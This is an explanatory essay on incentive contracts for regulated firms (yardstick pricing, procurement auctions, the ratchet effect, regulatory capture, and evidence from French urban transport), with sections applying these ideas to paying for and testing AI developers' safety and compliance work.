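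In the third, simulated providers faced a limit of 0.6 on the gap between two groups' rates of favourable predictions. The regulator's measure tended to overstate the gap. It kept out providers that broke the limit, but compliant ones joined only if their true gap was about 0.45 or less. These results support the mathematics, but they come from simulations and an image classifier, and no provider had real money at stake.

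### What a pass leaves unproved

Even when the mechanism works as intended, some bad models get through. A non-compliant provider can't expect to earn more than its fee, so its chance of reaching the cap is at most the fee divided by the cap. With a fee of 15 and a cap of 250, the limit is 6 per cent. The regulator can lower this limit by raising the cap or lowering the fee, but a good model then needs more test cases to reach the cap.

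The mechanism also relies on incentives alone and does not physically stop a provider from entering. Singh and colleagues assume that a provider stays out if it expects to lose money, but a developer might accept a loss on the licence if it expects an early lead to bring later profits.

Rarer failures take more tests to rule out. A model that fails once in 100 cases still has about a 5 per cent chance of passing 300 test cases in a row. To rule out a failure rate of one in 10,000 with the same confidence, the regulator would need the model to pass about 30,000 cases. These cases would also have to resemble actual use, but people trying to misuse a model will look for requests that the testers did not try. For rare and very large harms, testing therefore has some of the same difficulty as waiting for accidents, although a regulator can run 30,000 tests much sooner than it can observe 30,000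 years of operation.

Limited releases have a similar problem. In Guerreiro and colleagues' model, short-term harm can differ from long-term harm, and some uncertainty remains even after an informative test. A regulator might reasonably withdraw a system that did little harm in its trial because the system could still do much more harm later.

A test of a model also reveals little about the precautions around it, such as how well the developer protects the model from theft or how quickly its staff respond when something goes wrong. If the regulator pays only for test results, the developer will neglect this unmeasured work. To reimburse the developer for the work instead, the regulator would need some way to judge how much it should cost.

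## Can other firms' costs be used to set the payment?

When several firms do the same safety work, the regulator can use what the others spend to judge what the work should cost one of them. If every firm has to do the work, the regulator can pay each one according to the others' costs. If the regulator needs only one firm, it can make the firms compete for the contract.

### Paying each firm according to the others' costs

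Shleifer (1985), in *A Theory of Yardstick Competition*, proposed that the price a regulated firm receives should depend on the costs of identical firms. Suppose firms A, B and C each carry out the safety programme from the running example in their own region. The regulator knows that all three have the same type, but not whether it is 100 or 110 (all figures are in millions of dollars). It pays each firm the average audited cost of the other two, plus 10 for the cost of efficient effort. Firm A receives

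½(C_B + C_C) + 10

A's own cost does not appear in this formula, so A keeps every dollar it saves, as it would under a fixed price. It therefore makes the efficient effort of 20, and so do B and C. If the type is 100, each firm spends 80 and receives 90. If it is 110, each spends 90 and receives 100. The regulator pays 95 per firm on average, as a fully informed regulator would, and no firm earns a rent.

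The regulator in this example has to know that efficient effort costs 10. In the version of Shleifer's model that Armstrong and Sappington present, the regulator does not need to know the cost of effort, because firms' spending on cost reduction appears in their accounts and the regulator can average that spending too.

The regulator must leave A's own cost out of the average. If it averaged all three firms, A would bear only two-thirds of each extra dollar of its cost and would cut its effort to about 13. Shleifer describes Medicare's payments to US hospitals, which depend on the patient's diagnosis, as a very similar scheme. Excluding a hospital's own cost matters much less there than with three firms, because one hospital barely affects a national average.

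The table shows what happens when the firms do not all behave this way or are not all alike. Profit is calculated after subtracting the cost of effort.

| Situation (type 100 unless stated) | Audited cost of A, B, C | Payment to A, B, C | Profit of A, B, C |
|---|---|---|---|
| All make full effort | 80, 80, 80 | 90, 90, 90 | 0, 0, 0 |
| A makes half the effort | 90, 80, 80 | 90, 95, 95 | −2.5, 5, 5 |
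| C has an old plant (type 110) | 80, 80, 90 | 95, 95, 90 | 5, 5, −10 |
| All agree to make no effort | 100, 100, 100 | 110, 110, 110 | 10, 10, 10 |
| All should spend 4 on care, but C does not | 84, 84, 80 | 92, 92, 94 | −2, −2, 4 |

In the third row, C faces harder conditions than the others. All three firms still have a reason to make the full effort, but C would lose 10, so it would refuse the contract. The total payment of 280 exactly covers the cost of the work and the effort, but the regulator has given too much of it to A and B.

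If the regulator can see that C's plant is old and knows that this adds 10 to C's costs, it can add 10 to C's payment and subtract 10 from C's cost when it calculates the other two payments. Shleifer extends the scheme to firms with such observable differences. The adjustment should depend on something the firm can't change. Paying more to plants with more staff, for example, would encourage them to hire. Armstrong and Sappington add that the regulator needs detailed knowledge of the differences, since a poor adjustment can leave some firms in financial trouble and others with large profits.

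The scheme also discourages firms from finding improvements that others can copy. Suppose each dollar A saves by a new method also saves B and C 50 cents each. A's payment falls by 50 cents for each dollar it saves, so A keeps only half of its savings and makes an effort of 10. The efficient effort would be 40, because the three firms together save two dollars for each dollar A saves.

Paying firms this way protects them from shared bad luck. If a storm adds 3 to every firm's costs, every firm's payment rises by 3. But a firm bears the whole loss if its own pump fails, and a cautious firm will want more protection. Armstrong and Sappington conclude that the regulator should then weaken the reward for low cost, though it should generally still base part of the payment on other firms' results.

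### Auctioning the contract

Suppose instead that the regulator needs only one firm, for example to build and run a testing centre. *Auctioning Incentive Contracts* (Laffont and Tirole, 1987) studies how the regulator should choose among firms that know their own costs, when the winner can then work to reduce its costs.

Each bidder's type is 100 or 110 with equal probability, independently of the others. With only one firm, the regulator's best menu of linear contracts was a choice between a fixed price of 95 and a fee of 52.5 plus half of audited cost. The low-cost firm made 5 because it could have made the same amount by claiming a high cost.

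When two firms bid, a firm that claims a high cost may lose the contract. The regulator picks the firm that reports the lower cost and tosses a coin if the reports are the same. A low-cost firm wins with probability ¾ if it tells the truth and ¼ if it claims a high cost, so its expected profit from lying is only ¼ × 5 = 1.25. The regulator can match this by giving an honest low-cost firm a profit of 1.67 when it wins, which lowers the fixed price to 91.67.

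| Bidders | Chance of a low-cost winner | Low-cost winner's profit | Regulator's average payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 5.00 | 98.75 |
| 2 | 75% | 1.67 | 94.38 |
| 3 | 87.5% | 0.71 | 92.19 |
| 5 | 97% | 0.16 | 90.55 |

The regulator gains both because low-cost firms make less profit and because it is more likely to find one.

A high-cost winner still gets 52.5 plus half of its cost, however many firms bid. With more bidders, low-cost firms are less tempted to imitate a high-cost firm, which favors a stronger reward for cutting costs, but high-cost firms also win less often, so their effort matters less. Each extra bidder halves both the average rent and the chance of a high-cost winner, so the best cost share stays at one half. The winner's incentive to cut costs therefore depends only on its own type, a result Laffont and Tirole call the separation property.

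In their auction, the winner's fixed payment rises with the second-lowest announced cost. With two bidders, a low-cost winner would get a fixed price of 92.5 if its rival reported a high cost and 90 if its rival reported a low one. Its average profit is the same as before, and a firm then does best to report truthfully whatever it expects its rival to report. In the later, similarly titled *Auctioning incentive contracts*, Branco finds that the main features survive when the bidders have a common cost that none of them knows when bidding.

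If the regulator expects some bidders to have higher costs than others, it may do better to favour the higher-cost bidders. The likely low-cost firms then have to bid more competitively, although the contract will sometimes go to a firm that doesn't have the lowest costs.

### Collusion, neglect and rescue

Firms that would lose from a comparison can agree to defeat it. In the fourth row of the first table, A, B and C agree to make no effort, and each makes 10. Any one of them could make 20 by secretly returning to full effort, and this temptation to cheat is the usual reason such agreements break down. But the other two firms' payments would then fall from 110 to 100, so they would find out. In an auction, a firm whose only rival agrees not to bid faces the one-firm menu again, and a low-cost winner makes 5 instead of 1.67.

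A regulator that compares firms' reports of their types, instead of their audited costs, has a similar problem. Suppose two firms have the same type six times in ten, so that one firm's report can replace the engineers' inspection described earlier. A firm that reports 110 gets 100, plus 20 if the other firm also reports 110 or minus 30 if it doesn't. A low-cost firm gains nothing by lying if it expects the other firm to be honest. But if each firm expects the other to report 110 whatever its true type, both will report 110. Each then receives 120, and a low-cost firm makes a profit of 30.

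Economists have designed rewards that rule out this second outcome when firms act separately, but explicit agreements are harder to prevent. Armstrong and Sappington cite Tangerås, who found that when firms coordinate, the value of comparing them becomes negligible as their costs approach perfect correlation, though almost identical firms would be the easiest to compare if they acted independently.

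The comparison also depends on all firms meeting a common standard that an inspector can verify. In the last row of the first table, C saves 4 by neglecting care that no inspector sees, and it keeps the saving. Its lower costs reduce the payments to A and B, which lose 2 each although they took care. They may then neglect care too. A similar problem arises in an auction, because a firm that plans to skip unseen care that costs 4 can bid 4 lower.

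Finally, firms must believe that the regulator will not rescue them. Suppose A expects that, if it runs short, the regulator will cover its audited cost plus the usual 10. A can then stop making an effort, spend 100 and still make 10. Its high cost raises B's and C's payments to 100 each, so they make 10 as well. The regulator pays 310 instead of 270.

An auction gives firms another reason to count on being bailed out or abandoning the job. Suppose a job will cost either 80 or 120, with equal probability, and the winner learns which only after signing. A firm that must finish the job needs a price of at least 100 to break even on average. A firm with no assets, which can abandon the job if it costs 120, can bid just over 80. It wins the auction, and half the time the regulator has to find more money or another firm.

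### An auction for AI compliance

*Auction-Based Regulation for Artificial Intelligence* (Bornstein, Che and colleagues, 2024) applies auction theory to AI developers. Each developer wants permission to release its own model, so the regulator does not choose one winner. Instead, it offers a premium, such as a tax credit or faster approval, to developers whose models comply better than their rivals'.

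The regulator first sets a minimum level of compliance. Each developer decides how much to spend on making its model comply, then submits the model for testing. This spending is its bid, and economists call the arrangement an all-pay auction because developers can't get the money back if they lose. The regulator rejects any model below the minimum and pairs up the rest at random. Both developers in a pair may release their models, but only the one with the more compliant model gets the premium.

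Under a plain minimum standard, a developer has no reason to spend more than the minimum costs, which is p. With the premium, Bornstein and colleagues find an equilibrium in which a developer that values the premium at v spends

p + v·F(v) − ∫ F(z) dz, from z = 0 to v

where F(v) is the probability that a randomly chosen rival values the premium at less than v. Developers that value the premium more spend more, so F(v) is also the developer's chance of winning.

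Suppose the minimum costs $50 million to reach, and a developer values release at $48 million and the premium at $20 million. Under the plain standard it would lose $2 million, so it stays out. In one of the cases that Bornstein and colleagues work out, where every total value up to $100 million is equally likely, it has about a 55 per cent chance of winning the premium. It spends $55.5 million and expects to make about $3.5 million, so it takes part. (The figures are approximate, because the formula for F counts some rivals that would do better to stay out.)

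In simulations with two distributions of developers' values, the auction raised spending on compliance by up to 20 per cent and participation by up to 15 per cent compared with the plain standard. Participation hardly changed when the minimum was very cheap or very expensive to reach. Bornstein and colleagues also ran 100,000 simulated auctions in which one developer spent up to 50 per cent more or less than the formula recommends, and that developer did worse whether it spent more or less.

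These simulations test the mathematics, not how real developers behave. The model also assumes that more spending always increases compliance. To support this assumption, the researchers trained image classifiers on increasingly balanced sets of faces. As the minority group's share of the data rose from 5 to 50 per cent, a measure of unequal error rates fell from about 22.6 to 9.4. This is reasonable evidence that the assumption holds for one kind of fairness, but it may not hold for the safety of a frontier model.

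The comparison with the plain standard leaves out the cost of the premium. A developer that values the premium at $20 million wins $11.1 million of that value on average and spends only $5.5 million more than the minimum. If the premium is cash and the developer would have complied anyway, the regulator pays about two dollars for each extra dollar the developer spends on compliance. Offering faster approval instead of cash might cost the regulator much less.

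The auction also does not reveal what compliance should cost. Each developer privately knows how much it values release and the premium, but all developers face the same compliance cost. If costs differed, a developer with low costs might win without trying very hard.

With few developers, random pairing also makes winning the premium depend partly on luck. If there are four, the two most compliant models are paired with each other one time in three, and the second-best then gets nothing while a less compliant model wins the other pairing. Bornstein and colleagues suggest repeating the draw many times and splitting the premium based on the results, or sharing it out by rank.

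### A handful of rival developers

Rival AI developers test their models for many of the same dangers, so a regulator could learn something by comparing their testing costs. But developers differ in how many models they release, how large the models are and whether users can download them. Developers choose these things, so adjusting payments for them would affect what they build. The regulator would also have very little data for estimating the adjustments. With five developers, a formula with a base cost and four adjustments could fit every developer's costs exactly, including any wasteful spending.

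Developers are also unlikely to meet the condition that firms don't collude. A small group can easily agree on what to spend, especially if shared liability already gives them a reason to cooperate. Bornstein and colleagues' auction has the same weakness. If all developers agreed to do only the minimum, and the regulator broke ties at random, each would have an equal chance of winning the premium without spending more. Even without collusion, a developer paid according to its rivals' costs would lose money by publishing a cheaper way to test models, even though the regulator should want it to share such discoveries.

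The threat not to rescue a firm is more believable for a model developer than for a region's only water company, because other developers could continue if one withdrew a model. A developer that earns far more from its models than it spends on safety work would also be unlikely to need rescue.

The largest gap is the lack of a common standard for measuring compliance. Bornstein and colleagues assume that the regulator can measure compliance as a single score, and leave the design of a realistic testing procedure to future work. They suggest that developers could give the regulator access to the model or hand over its weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, with audits and legal penalties to deter cheating. Without such a procedure, a regulator that paid developers according to one another's costs could not tell whether a developer had low costs because it was efficient or because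 it had neglected compliance.

An auction of the kind Laffont and Tirole studied would suit a shared service, such as a secure testing centre, but not work that every developer must do on its own models. The regulator needs only one supplier for a shared service and can invite bids from firms that don't develop AI.

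## What changes when contracts are renewed or the regulator can be influenced?

Safety programmes usually outlast a single contract. When a contract comes up for renewal, the regulator has seen which terms the firm chose and would like to use that knowledge to pay less. A firm that expects this will behave differently under the first contract.

### The ratchet effect

Suppose the safety programme in the running example runs for two years, the interest rate is 10 per cent, and the regulator writes a new contract each year. The firm's type is the same in both years. In the first year, the regulator offers the earlier menu, a fixed price of $95 million or a fee of $52.5 million plus half of audited cost. It must make the second-year offer before the auditors finish the first year's accounts, so it infers the firm's type from the contract the firm chose.

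A low-cost firm that takes the fixed price makes 5 this year and nothing next year, because the regulator will then know its type and offer 90. If it takes the half-share contract, it also makes 5 this year, but the regulator then believes the firm's costs are high and offers it 100 next year, which gives it a profit of 10. That profit is worth about 9.1 today, so the low-cost firm will pretend to be high-cost.

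A firm is reluctant to show low costs today because the regulator will pay it less tomorrow, which economists call the ratchet effect. Freixas, Guesnerie and Tirole (1985), in *Planning under Incomplete Information and the Ratchet Effect*, studied it in centrally planned economies, where firms produced less than they could to avoid harder targets later. Laffont and Tirole (1988), in *The Dynamics of Incentive Contracts*, mention garment workers at Levi's who hid inventories to avoid looking too productive. A tax credit that pays only for spending above a firm's recent average has a similar flaw, because spending more this year raises next year's baseline.

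To make the low-cost firm reveal itself, the regulator has to pay it the missing 9.1 in advance, which raises the fixed price to 104.1. But the high-cost firm can do the work under a fixed price for a total cost of 100, including its effort, so it takes the 104.1, makes 4.1, and quits when the regulator offers it 90 the next year. According to Armstrong and Sappington, Laffont and Tirole call this strategy "take the money and run". Requiring an audited cost of 80 would not prevent it, because the high-cost firm could reach 80 with an effort of 30, at a total cost of 102.5, and still make 1.6.

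The regulator can keep the two types apart by making the high-cost contract less attractive to the low-cost firm. If the high-cost firm bears only one-eleventh of its costs, a low-cost firm that imitates it makes 0.9 this year instead of 5. The fixed price can then fall to 100, and the high-cost firm gains nothing by taking it. In the first year, though, the high-cost firm is reimbursed for almost all its costs and makes hardly any effort to save money. Armstrong and Sappington describe a similar remedy in which the regulator varies the amount of work instead of the cost share. The regulator asks the low-cost firm for more work than is efficient and the high-cost firm for less, so that neither wants the other's contract.

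### Many types, many years

These repairs work only when there are just two types of firm. Laffont and Tirole prove that when a firm's type can lie anywhere in a range, no first-year payment schedule leads every firm to reveal its type.

Let V(x) be the first-year profit of a firm of type β that behaves exactly as type x would, and let δ be the value today of a dollar next year, here about 0.91. If the firm poses as slightly cheaper than it is, the regulator will offer it too little next year, but the firm can quit, so it loses nothing. To keep it from doing this, V must not rise as x falls below β:

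V′(β) ≥ 0

If the firm poses as dearer by a small amount d, it makes d next year. The regulator will ask for the efficient effort, at which the last unit costs a dollar, and the firm needs d less of it. To keep it from doing this, the first-year loss has to outweigh the gain:

V′(β) + δ ≤ 0

Since δ is positive, no schedule can satisfy both conditions.

The regulator can still sort firms into a few groups and assign one audited cost to each group. Laffont and Tirole show that when the cost of effort rises with the square of effort, these assigned costs must be at least δ/ψ″ apart, where ψ″ is the rate at which the marginal cost of effort rises. In the running example ψ″ is 1/20, so the gap is at least 18.2. If the types range only from 100 to 110, sorting them this way would badly distort their efforts. Laffont and Tirole find that when the range of types is small, the regulator does best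 by having almost all firms show the same cost, unless it uses a much more complicated arrangement in which very different types still often do so.

Suppose the accounts do arrive in time for the renewal, and every firm shows an audited cost of 90. A firm of type 110 needs an effort of 20 to reach that cost, and a firm of type 100 needs 10. Under the earlier two-contract menu, these efforts are reversed. Average effort is 15 in both cases, so the ratchet effect need not reduce effort overall, but the firms that could reach the lowest costs no longer do. Laffont and Tirole get the same result when the types are spread evenly over a small range. In their example, the highest-cost firms even work harder than is efficient, because the regulator sets a demanding target to limit how far low-cost firms can reduce their effort.

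Freixas and colleagues reached a more optimistic conclusion. Their planner sees a firm's output but not its cost, and offers a lump sum plus a bonus for each unit. A productive firm can hide its productivity by producing only as much as an unproductive one would, but it then forfeits some of its bonus. Productive firms all hide if the bonus is low, all reveal themselves if it is high enough, and each reveal themselves with some probability if it is in between. If a higher bonus makes hiding more expensive, the best first-year bonus is at least as high as it would be if there were only one year.

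Full revelation can be expensive, however. In their example, cost rises with the square of output. If a productive firm produces twice as much as an unproductive one at any given bonus, and interest is 10 per cent, all productive firms reveal themselves only when the bonus is about 35 per cent above what a unit of output is worth to the planner, after allowing for the cost of raising the money. Laffont and Tirole attribute the difference between the two papers to the number of types. They conclude that firms in this position can be given only weak rewards for low cost, and a regulator that faces many similar firms should give that conclusion more weight.

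A longer relationship does not solve the problem. Gerardi and Maestri, in *Dynamic Contracting with Limited Commitment and the Ratchet Effect*, model an employer and a worker who may deal with each other forever. When both are very patient and the worker is unlikely to be productive, the employer offers a contract that productive and unproductive workers both accept, and it never learns which type it has hired. If the worker is likely to be productive, the employer drops the unproductive type at the start. A regulator that needs the firm cannot do this.

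*The Ratchet Effect Re-examined* (2014) studies the case where even the firm doesn't know how hard the job is, as may happen with new kinds of safety work. If the firm slacks, the regulator sees poor results, concludes that the job is hard and offers easier terms next time. To discourage slacking, the regulator has to reward results more strongly now. But then the firm has a reason to work extra hard for a year, collect the reward and quit when the regulator concludes that the job must be easy.

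### What a promise is worth

This happens because the regulator uses what it learns. If it could bind itself, it would do best to offer the same menu in both years, whatever the firm chose in the first. The low-cost firm would make 5 each year and have no reason to hide its low costs. Laffont and Tirole doubt that regulators can usually make such a promise, because one administration cannot bind the next and it is hard to write a contract for tasks and technologies that do not exist yet.

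Even after signing a binding two-year contract, the regulator and the firm may both want to change it, a problem Laffont and Tirole studied in 1990. Under the menu, the high-cost firm bears half its costs, makes an effort of only 10 and receives 102.5. After the first year, the regulator knows that this firm's costs are high and no longer needs a weak contract to deter a low-cost firm from claiming high costs. If it replaced the second year's contract with a fixed price of 101, the firm would gain 1 and the regulator would save 1.5. Both sides would want the change, so a court would have little reason to stop it.

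The low-cost firm foresees this and now expects to make at least 10 in the second year by posing as high-cost, so the regulator must promise it as much for revealing that its costs are low. The regulator can do that with a fixed price of 95 in the first year and 100 in the second. Because part of the reward comes in the second year, the high-cost firm can't profit by taking this contract and leaving after the first. It would lose 5 in the first year and only break even in the second. The binding contract therefore separates the two types, but the low-cost firm's profit rises.

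| Arrangement | Average payment, year 1 | Average payment, year 2 | Both years, in today's money | Low-cost firm's profit, in today's money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same menu both years, promise kept | 98.75 | 98.75 | 188.5 | 9.5 |
| Two-year contract that both sides may change | 98.75 | 100 | 189.7 | 14.1 |
| Yearly contracts, one contract for both types in year 1 | 99.4 | 98.75 | 189.1 | 12.0 |
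| Yearly contracts, types separated in year 1 | 104.1 | 95 | 190.5 | 10.0 |

In the third row, the regulator starts with the best single contract from earlier, a fee of 76.875 plus a quarter of cost. It learns nothing from the first year, so it has nothing to exploit in the second. On these figures, pooling the types is cheaper than separating them, with or without a binding contract. Armstrong and Sappington describe such pooling as a costly way for a regulator to increase its power to commit. They add that complete pooling is never quite the best policy in their model with binding contracts, because the regulator gains if the low-cost firm reveals itself at least occasionally.

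The low-cost firm does better in every row where the regulator can't keep its promise, because the firm can profit from its private cost information for an extra year. But a firm that has already sunk money into equipment can still lose from a broken promise.

The worst arrangement here costs only 2 more than the best, on a bill of about 190. The difference would be larger if the types were further apart or the relationship lasted longer.

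### How long should a contract last?

A regulator that cannot promise to ignore what it learns about a firm's costs can check them less often. Armstrong and Sappington point out that a firm has more reason to cut its costs when the regulator is slow to detect the savings.

If the regulator resets a fixed price every year to the previous year's audited cost plus a set sum for effort, a firm that saves a dollar this year gets a dollar less next year. At a 10 percent discount rate, that loss is worth 91 cents today, so the firm keeps only 9 cents. The contract is nominally a fixed price, but the firm in effect bears only about one-eleventh of its costs. If the regulator instead fixes the price for five years and then resets it using only the fifth year's accounts, the firm keeps everything it saves in the first four years.

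The same arithmetic applies to care. Skipping care that costs 4 saves the firm 4 this year but lowers next year's price by 4, for a net gain of about 0.36. If care cuts the chance of an accident by one percentage point, the firm takes care if an accident would cost it at least 36, compared with 400 under a price that never changes. Frequent resets therefore reduce the rewards for both neglecting care and improving efficiency. But if the firm neglects care anyway, the regulator mistakes the saving for efficiency and sets a price that no longer covers the care.

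Longer contracts also cost the regulator more when technology improves quickly. Suppose the cost of the programme will fall by either 4 or 12 a year, with equal probability, and nobody knows which when the contract begins. A firm that can walk away will not accept a price that falls faster than its costs, so the contract can only include a fall of 4 a year. If costs in fact fall by 12, the regulator overpays under a five-year contract by 8 in the second year, 16 in the third, and 80 in total. Averaged over the two cases, the overpayment is 8 a year. With two-year contracts it is 2 a year, and with yearly contracts the regulator avoids it. These overpayments are much larger than the loss from the ratchet effect in the table. If several firms do the same work, the regulator could reduce the overpayment by tying each firm's price to the other firms' costs.

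Rapid change also weakens the ratchet effect, because last year's cost becomes a poorer guide to this year's. Suppose there is an even chance that a new technology will give the firm a new type next year, with low and high cost again equally likely. Passing as high-cost this year is then worth 6.25 next year instead of 10. If the firm drew a new type every year, it would lose nothing by revealing its current one. Short contracts therefore do the least damage in fast-changing industries, which is where long contracts do the most. Even there, a firm with a lasting advantage, such as better engineers, will still want to hide it.

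### An official with something to hide

The analysis so far assumes that the regulator is a single body that acts for the public. In practice, a government relies on officials to find out what the work costs, and the firm may influence them. Laffont and Tirole (1991) argue in *The Politics of Government Decision-Making* that the government should respond by reducing what interest groups stand to gain from regulation. Armstrong and Sappington present a simple version of the model, which also applies to the running example.

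An official has an even chance of finding proof that the firm is low-cost (type 100) when it is, and finds nothing when the firm's type is 110. The official can hide proof but can't invent it. When the government sees the proof, it pays 90 and the firm makes no profit. Otherwise it offers a menu of contracts under which the low-cost firm makes 10b, where b is the high-cost firm's cost share. The low-cost firm would therefore pay the official up to 10b to hide the proof.

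The firm might offer a favour other than cash, such as a well-paid job later or a low price for a service that politicians care about. Such favours usually cost the firm more than they are worth to the official. Suppose a favour worth $1 to the official costs the firm $2. The firm can then offer at most 5b, and the government can secure the proof by promising the official a reward of 5b for producing it.

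| Official | High-cost firm's share of cost (b) | Low-cost firm's profit if undetected | Average total payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finds nothing | 0.5 | 5 | 98.75 |
| Honest | 0.75 | 7.5 | 97.19 |
| Open to influence, and rewarded for proof | 0.625 | 6.25 | 98.05 |

An honest official catches half of the low-cost firms, so the government loses less by leaving profit to the rest and can reward the high-cost firm more strongly for saving money. When the official is open to influence, each increase in b also raises the reward the government has to pay the official, so it chooses a lower b, though still a higher one than if the official found nothing. Laffont and Tirole's finding that the threat of capture weakens incentives is therefore a comparison with an honest official. The firm would gain if it could buy the official's silence, but the government's precautions leave it with less profit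 than it would have under an honest official.

If a favour cost the firm only what it was worth to the official, the reward would have to rise to 10b, and a government that wanted only to minimise its payments would gain nothing from the official's discoveries. The calculation also assumes that the government can't fine officials who find nothing. If it could, and officials cared only about their average income, it could balance the fines against the rewards and get the proof at no cost on average.

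Laffont and Tirole also find that an interest group has more power when it benefits from the government's ignorance. This is because a firm can pay an official to hide evidence about its costs, but customers who want that evidence published can't pay the official to find evidence that doesn't exist.

Boyer and Porrini, in *Modeling the Choice Between Regulation and Liability in Terms of Social Welfare*, examine capture when the firm's level of care is hidden. They represent a captured regulator as one that values the firm's profit too highly, and compare it with a private lender that is liable for accidents and gives the firm's profit no weight. In the earlier example of a firm with nothing to lose, the $396 million bonus was worth paying only if an accident would do more than about $12.3 billion of harm. A captured regulator that counted each dollar of the firm's profit as $1.20 would pay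 the bonus once the harm exceeded $4.4 billion, while the lender would pay it only if the harm exceeded $39.6 billion.

Capture therefore makes this regulator too willing to pay for safety, because the firm profits only if the regulator asks for care. If a firm on a fixed price profits from neglecting care, it would instead press the regulator to overlook the neglect.

### Who decides which costs to repay?

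In the capture model, everyone accepts the audited cost. But when a regulator reimburses costs, officials must decide which bills belong to the safety programme, and the firm has good reason to influence those decisions too.

Suppose the firm submits doubtful bills of x, which an official can allow or refuse. Since the firm bears a share b of its costs anyway, approval is worth (1 − b)x to it. A low-cost firm whose official also has proof of its type then has a total of

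10b + (1 − b)x

to gain from influence. Under a single fixed price this is 10, and under reimbursement it is x. Reimbursement reduces the stakes if the doubtful bills come to less than 10, or about a tenth of the total. If they come to more, Laffont and Tirole's conclusion is reversed, and weaker cost incentives make officials more worth influencing. The 6 per cent overcharging in the 1984 Defense Department audit would be under the limit. Safety work could easily be over it, because it is hard to separate from ordinary maintenance.

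Reimbursement also gives more firms a reason to seek influence. A high-cost firm has no reason to hide its type, but it gains as much as a low-cost firm when an official approves a doubtful bill. It also has more opportunities to seek influence, because it submits bills all year, while the official reports on its type only once per contract.

An improper payment is easier to detect afterwards than an official's silence about a firm's low costs. The bill remains on file, and a second auditor can ask why the first allowed it, whereas the silence may leave no trace. Armstrong and Sappington cite research in which a second regulator guards against capture, either by reporting a corrupt colleague or by seeing only part of the firm's performance. The government can also restrict what officials may decide. *The politics of government decision making: regulatory institutions*, a related working paper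 by Laffont and Tirole, argues that such restrictions affect how readily officials side with interest groups. A strict list of allowable costs would leave officials fewer decisions open to influence, but it would also exclude useful safety work that its writers had not foreseen.

A fixed price prevents disputes over bills only while the job stays the same. If the regulator changes the safety standard halfway through, an official must decide how much to add to the price, and the firm again knows more about the cost than the official does. The theory suggests that reimbursement is less open to influence when outsiders can check the bills, and that a fixed price is less open to it when the job is unlikely to change. French public transport offers some evidence on how much political influence affects contracts in practice.

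## What happened when governments used these contracts?

French cities are useful for testing the theory because they buy much the same bus and tram service under two opposite types of contract. A local authority sets the routes, fares and level of service, and usually one company runs the network. Fares cover only about half of operating costs, and subsidies cover the rest. The authority bases the subsidy on the expected deficit under a fixed-price contract, but covers the actual deficit under a cost-plus, or cost-reimbursement, contract.

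### Did fixed prices make French buses cheaper?

Gagnepain and Ivaldi (2002), in *Incentive regulatory policies*, followed 59 urban networks from 1985 to 1993. They left out cities of fewer than 100,000 people and had no data on Paris, Lyon or Marseille. In their cost model, each operator has a hidden level of inefficiency, which its managers can reduce through hidden effort. The model's estimate of average cost for an average-sized network is about 4 per cent lower under a fixed price than under cost-plus.

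In the raw figures, however, average cost was 30 per cent higher in the fixed-price networks than in the cost-plus networks. Gagnepain and Ivaldi attribute this to differences in scale, so their result depends on how well their model corrects for scale. They also assume, following theory, that managers make no effort under cost-plus contracts, and do not test this. The model fit the data much better than an ordinary cost model with no hidden information, which gives the approach some support, but the 4 per cent saving is still a model estimate rather than a measurement.

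Unlike firms in the theory of menus, French operators did not sort themselves between contracts by cost. Inefficiency was spread similarly under cost-plus and fixed-price contracts, although one of the two parameters that would reveal a difference is statistically significant on its own. History seems to explain better which contract each city used. Nearly all cities used cost-plus in the 1970s, when they were keen to provide a universal service, and many switched to fixed prices as costs ran out of control. By 1995 only a quarter of networks were on cost-plus. Between 1985 and 1993, however, authorities renewed contracts automatically, and only 1.1 per cent of arrangements changed from one form to the other. Comparing the two contracts is therefore fairer, because efficient operators had not simply picked fixed prices.

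When Gagnepain and Ivaldi ranked the networks by wasted cost, the 16 least wasteful all had fixed-price contracts. Seventeen of the next 21 had cost-plus contracts, although their underlying inefficiency was about the same as the first group's. Part of this pattern is built in, because the model's estimate of effort depends on the type of contract. The most wasteful networks were split almost evenly between the two types, so a fixed price was not enough to make a very badly run network efficient.

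They also calculated what each city would gain or lose under the best menu that an authority could design if it knew only the range of inefficiency across the industry. The seven cost-plus cities in their published comparison would all gain, from about €0.1 million a year in Cannes to €3.8 million in Bordeaux (converted from francs), while the seven fixed-price cities would all lose. Four of the fixed-price cities, including Lille and Nantes, were already doing almost as well as a fully informed authority could.

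This does not contradict the theory, because a menu that is best for a poorly informed authority can be worse than a single well-chosen price. Gagnepain and Ivaldi infer that the fixed-price authorities knew a good deal about their operators, and conjecture that a fixed price needs a better-informed regulator. That should concern a regulator buying something new. French cities had run bus services for decades, yet French experts still criticised the authorities buying them for not knowing how many buses a network needed.

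### What did renegotiation cost?

A 1993 law required French authorities to put contracts out to tender when they expired, typically after about five years. Operators complained that this was too short. Gagnepain, Ivaldi and Martimort (*The Cost of Contract Renegotiation*, 2012) tested the complaint with data on 49 networks from 1987 to 2001. They assumed that authorities offered operators a choice between fixed-price and cost-plus contracts, and could improve the offer later.

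An operator that moved from cost-plus to a fixed price tended to get a larger subsidy than one that had been on a fixed price from the start. For an average network, the estimated subsidy was €16.5 million a year for an operator that switched and €13.5 million for one that started on a fixed price. The theory of renegotiation predicts this, because an operator that has turned down one fixed price will switch only for a better one.

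Gagnepain and colleagues report no sign of the ratchet effect, which would appear as a cut in subsidy for operators that had accepted a fixed price. French authorities seem to have been able to commit not to punish efficient operators, even though they couldn't commit not to make inefficient ones a better offer.

The researchers then simulated what would happen if authorities could commit fully. Over the whole relationship, operators' profits on an average network would rise by €8.2 million, or 11.5 per cent, and the cost to taxpayers would rise by €8 million, or 22.4 per cent. Society would gain only about €0.2 million if a euro counts the same whoever receives it. Operators therefore had good reason to lobby for longer contracts, which taxpayers had good reason to resist.

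In this simulation, a government that can keep its promises pays more and leaves operators with more profit, whereas the regulator in the running example paid less and left the firm with less. One likely reason is that the simulation covers only cities with right-wing governments, which, by the model's estimates, place some value on operators' profits. Such a government, once able to commit, would pay more to get more operators onto fixed prices. Whether a longer contract saves the public money therefore depends on what the authority is trying to achieve.

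A second simulation compared full commitment with a series of separate short contracts. On an average network, the short contracts left society €1.26 million worse off than full commitment. The loss was €0.53 million when the authority could sign a long contract but could not refuse to renegotiate it. This ranking agrees with theory, but the amounts are less reliable because the researchers had to change one of their estimates to run the comparison, which they offer only as an illustration.

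The study leaves out several things that could change the answer. Longer contracts might encourage operators to invest more, which would increase the gain. They might also keep new competitors out, although there was very little competition anyway, since most authorities received a bid only from the company already running the network.

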